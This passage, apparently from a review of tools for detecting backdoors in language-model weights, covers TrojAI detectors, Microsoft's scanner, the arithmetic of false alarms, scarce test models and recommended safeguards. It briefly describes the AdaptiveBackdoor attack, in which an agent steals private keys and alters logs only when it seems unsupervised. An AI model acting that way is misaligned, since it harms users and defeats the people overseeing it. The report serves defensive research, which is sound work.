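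| Current model sizes | Yes, since they don't interpret the weights | Yes, for the same reason | Tests on up to 14 billion weights |
| Adaptive attackers | Often get through until someone fixes the flaw | Some protection, without a guarantee | Evaded Khilar's method; few tests of others |
| Maintained software | Yes | Yes | Mostly research code |
| Agreed standards | Shared severity ratings, but no standard accuracy test | Shared lists of vulnerabilities | None |

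TrojAI's detectors are the strongest counterexample to the claim that no mature tool exists. NIST measured their accuracy on hidden models. For its official test, NIST required each team to package its detector with a standard interface for scanning and retraining, so that the software would remain usable after the competition.

Reese and colleagues report that many detectors worked well across different architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the model's accuracy. Someone scanning a stranger's model usually doesn't know how the stranger trained it.

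### Whether Microsoft's scanner counts

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their scanner as practical. Microsoft is more cautious in its announcement, saying the research is "laying the groundwork for a practical scanner". The announcement links to the paper and gives an email address for people who suspect a model is poisoned, but it offers no download, and Microsoft does not appear to have released the code. Microsoft does scan prominent models in Microsoft Foundry, its AI platform, but that service looks for malware.

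Without the code, outsiders would have to rebuild the scanner from the paper before they could test it. Promptfoo's *LLM Backdoor Trigger Reconstruction*, an entry in a database of AI security research, notes that nobody has independently verified the results. Haselhorst and colleagues came closest to an outside test, with a single trial that found only weak signs of the memorisation the scanner relies on.

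Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their own backdoored models, and both did worse than their developers had claimed. BAIT often returned a string that scored higher than the attacker's real target text, so it needed a language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues have a competing detector, so they aren't neutral testers, but these results are a reason to be careful with any figure that comes only from a tool's developers.

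Bullwinkel and colleagues could run that comparison partly because *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) came with public code. Its scanner therefore meets part of the fourth condition, but it only looks for payloads with fixed wording.

No mature tool exists for finding unknown backdoors in model weights, but hashes and signatures reliably check whether a file matches a trusted copy.

### No confirmed attacks to learn from

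Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild". TrojAI's detectors were also tried on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This evidence is partly circular, because a detector that misses backdoors makes them look rare. But the attacks on AI systems that have become public did not use backdoors either.

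In March 2026, security researchers found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository presented as a Qwen2 language model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a 10.2 KB pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. The repository contained no real weights, and users had downloaded it 108 times in three days.

Reese and colleagues mention other cases that partly resemble a weight backdoor. Attackers have tried to shift what Gmail's spam filter treats as spam. A ByteDance intern allegedly sabotaged a model's training by changing code. In PoisonGPT, researchers showed they could trick users into downloading a tampered model by giving it a name similar to a legitimate one. The first two cases involved no known hidden trigger, and the third was a demonstration.

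Press reports can give a different impression because they use "backdoor" more loosely. The Next Web writes that security companies have found models with "hidden backdoors" on Hugging Face since 2024. In conventional security, a backdoor is usually code that lets an attacker into a computer. Reese and colleagues describe malicious models from a public repository. Those models ran code and had no hidden triggers.

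The lack of real attacks slows the development of weight scanners. The fake Qwen2 model used an old PyTorch file format that file scanners were already known to mishandle, and every scanner on Hugging Face either reported no issue or hadn't finished its scan. The maintainers could see from this exactly what to fix. Developers of weight scanners have no such example, so they have to guess how a real attacker would poison a model. Companies also probably have little interest in paying for protection against an attack that nobody has seen.

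### Why realistic test models are scarce

Without real samples, researchers have to make their own. Bullwinkel and colleagues created 45 of the 47 backdoored models in their study. The other two came from Hugging Face, but the uploader wasn't hiding the backdoors, since both models have "backdoor-DEPLOYMENT" in their names.

TrojAI's public collection is the closest thing to a shared sample library, but only 194 of its 19,264 models (1%) come from its three rounds on large language models. Those 194 take up a quarter of the collection's storage. The three rounds had 11, 12 and 2 training models, while Huster and colleagues' weight classifier needs about 50 to train on.

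Making test models is also wasteful. NIST's tables list 28,235 models that it left out of the collection, either because they weren't accurate enough or because it had made too many. That is about three discarded models for every two in the collection. The waste is tolerable for small sentiment classifiers, which averaged 13 MB each in one round. Models in one of the language-model rounds averaged 12.7 GB, so a thousand of them would take up 12.7 TB.

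TrojAI's test models may also make detection look easier than it would be on a public hub. To limit false alarms, the organisers tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a clean model. Most models on a hub haven't had this preparation, so they could cause more false alarms.

In one language-model round, every trigger also had to work more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors had a perfect AUC of 1.0. When the organisers tried the same detectors on a small set of models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, though, weaker backdoors lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05. A developer can't assume a detector will work on an unreliable backdoor just because another detector did.

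False-positive rates should be easier to measure than miss rates. If backdoors are rare, a developer could scan several thousand ordinary models from Hugging Face and treat nearly every alarm as false. This would take a lot of computing if the scanner has to run each model, but it wouldn't require training new ones. It would be a much better test than scanning a dozen clean models from well-known companies.

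Missing reference models make the problem worse. Casper and colleagues point out that an open model is often modified and redistributed many times, sometimes in several countries, which makes it easier for a single contributor to add harmful behaviour such as a backdoor. An auditor may have the original base model but none of the versions in between.

### When a backdoor is a feature

Some backdoors are meant to protect a model. Reese and colleagues describe one called BackdoorAlign, which defends against customers who try to fine-tune away a model's safety training. The provider adds a few safety examples to the customer's training data, each starting with a secret prompt. When the model is in use, the provider puts the same prompt before every message, which makes the model more likely to answer safely.

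A perfect backdoor detector would flag this model, and whether that counts as a false positive depends on how the tester defines a backdoor. The same is true of natural trojans and of triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Two laboratories could test the same scanner on the same models and report different false-positive rates because they labelled the models differently.

A buyer might be able to use disclosure to separate acceptable conditional behaviours from problems. The supplier would list every deliberate conditional behaviour, and the auditor would treat anything else, including accidental weaknesses, as a problem.

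### A thousand false alarms for nine backdoors

Suppose a public hub has 100,000 models and 10 of them contain a backdoor. The true number is unknown. A scanner detects 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's did for fixed-text payloads, and has a false-positive rate of 1%:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.88, or about 9
- False alarms: 99,990 × 0.01, or about 1,000

Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If each takes half an hour to check, reviewers would spend about 500 hours finding nine backdoors. Better detection would hardly help, because even a scanner that caught every backdoor would find only one more. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one clean model in 11,000.

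AI-Infra-Guard's highest false-positive rate, 18.67%, means that the tool flags nearly one in five clean skills. Help Net Security confuses this with the share of flags that are false when it writes that close to one flag in five wastes someone's time. If 1% of skills were malicious and the tool caught them all, about 95% of its flags would be false.

The same weight scanner would be much more useful on models that are already under suspicion. Suppose attackers broke into a supplier and put backdoors in 10 of its 100 models. The scanner would raise about nine true alarms and one false one.

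A hub could also use a second scanner to check the first one's alarms. If the second scanner had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, about eight true alarms and ten false ones would remain. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, since a natural trojan that causes a false alarm in one method may well cause one in another. In TrojAI, combining detectors from different teams did work better than combining several from one team, but the benefit of combining detectors varied on the holdout models.

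The 1% rate is also only an assumption. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, which doesn't show that the rate is zero or even close to it. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms among n clean models is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. For 13 models, this approximation gives 23%, while the exact answer is 20.6%.

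| Clean models tested, with none flagged | Highest plausible false-positive rate | False alarms at that rate among 100,000 clean models |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 20,600 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

To show that a scanner's false-alarm rate is below 0.009%, a developer would need to scan about 34,000 clean models without a false alarm. That is more than three times as many clean models as TrojAI's whole collection contains.

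Even then, the limit applies only if the test models are a fair sample of the ones people will scan. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of public text models are fine-tunes whose makers deliberately disabled the safeguards. A test on official releases would include none of these models, and a scanner might well flag them because of their unusual training.

### What institutions recommend in the meantime

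Reese and colleagues, writing for a US government agency, advise organisations to combine careful data sourcing, checks on where a model came from, filters on the running model, ordinary cybersecurity and continuous monitoring for strange behaviour. For critical systems, they also recommend a certification body or a dedicated red team, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Microsoft similarly recommends securing the way developers build and deploy models, testing them with red teams and monitoring them in use.

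A certification body would need a reliable test, and Reese and colleagues say that standardised testing for AI security still needs work. A red team could start sooner, but it would have the usual difficulty of guessing an unknown trigger. The other safeguards don't depend on finding the backdoor before deployment.

Provenance checks can catch a tampered copy with a name similar to the original but, like signatures, not a backdoor in the original itself.

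Runtime filters check each input or answer while the model is in use. Chain-of-Scrutiny, one example in the TrojAI report, prompts the model to write out its reasoning and then checks whether the reasoning supports the answer. If the reasoning from Khilar's model gave Lima as the capital of Peru but its answer was Quito, the filter could flag the contradiction. However, an attacker might be able to train the model to produce false reasoning that supports the false answer. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that defences for language models lag behind the attacks.

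Restricted permissions matter most for agents, where the payload can be an action such as running code. Reese and colleagues describe how Apple's Private Cloud Compute limits what insiders can do by giving people access only to what they need and regularly resetting the computing environment, so unauthorised changes don't last. The same principle makes sense for a model, because an assistant without access to private keys can't leak them, whatever trigger it receives.

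Monitoring alone is less dependable. In an attack called AdaptiveBackdoor, an agent stole private keys and altered the logs, but only when there were signs that nobody was supervising it, such as a setting that turned off user confirmation. An operator who watched this agent closely might see only good behaviour, whereas a limit on its permissions would work whether or not anyone was watching.

Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems in making open models safe, grouped into five areas. One area is provenance and forensics, meaning tools for tracking how open models spread and what people do with them. They also warn that anyone who runs an open model can easily remove the filters around it. This is a serious problem if the user is malicious, but less so for a company that uses the filters to protect itself.

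They also point out that nobody can recall an open model after its release. A company that learns of a backdoor in a popular model would have to find its own copies and any fine-tunes based on them. The search would be much quicker if the company had recorded the digest and source of every checkpoint it uses.

The review also calls for openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. If developers published their training recipes, auditors could train clean models the same way and see how a detector scores them.
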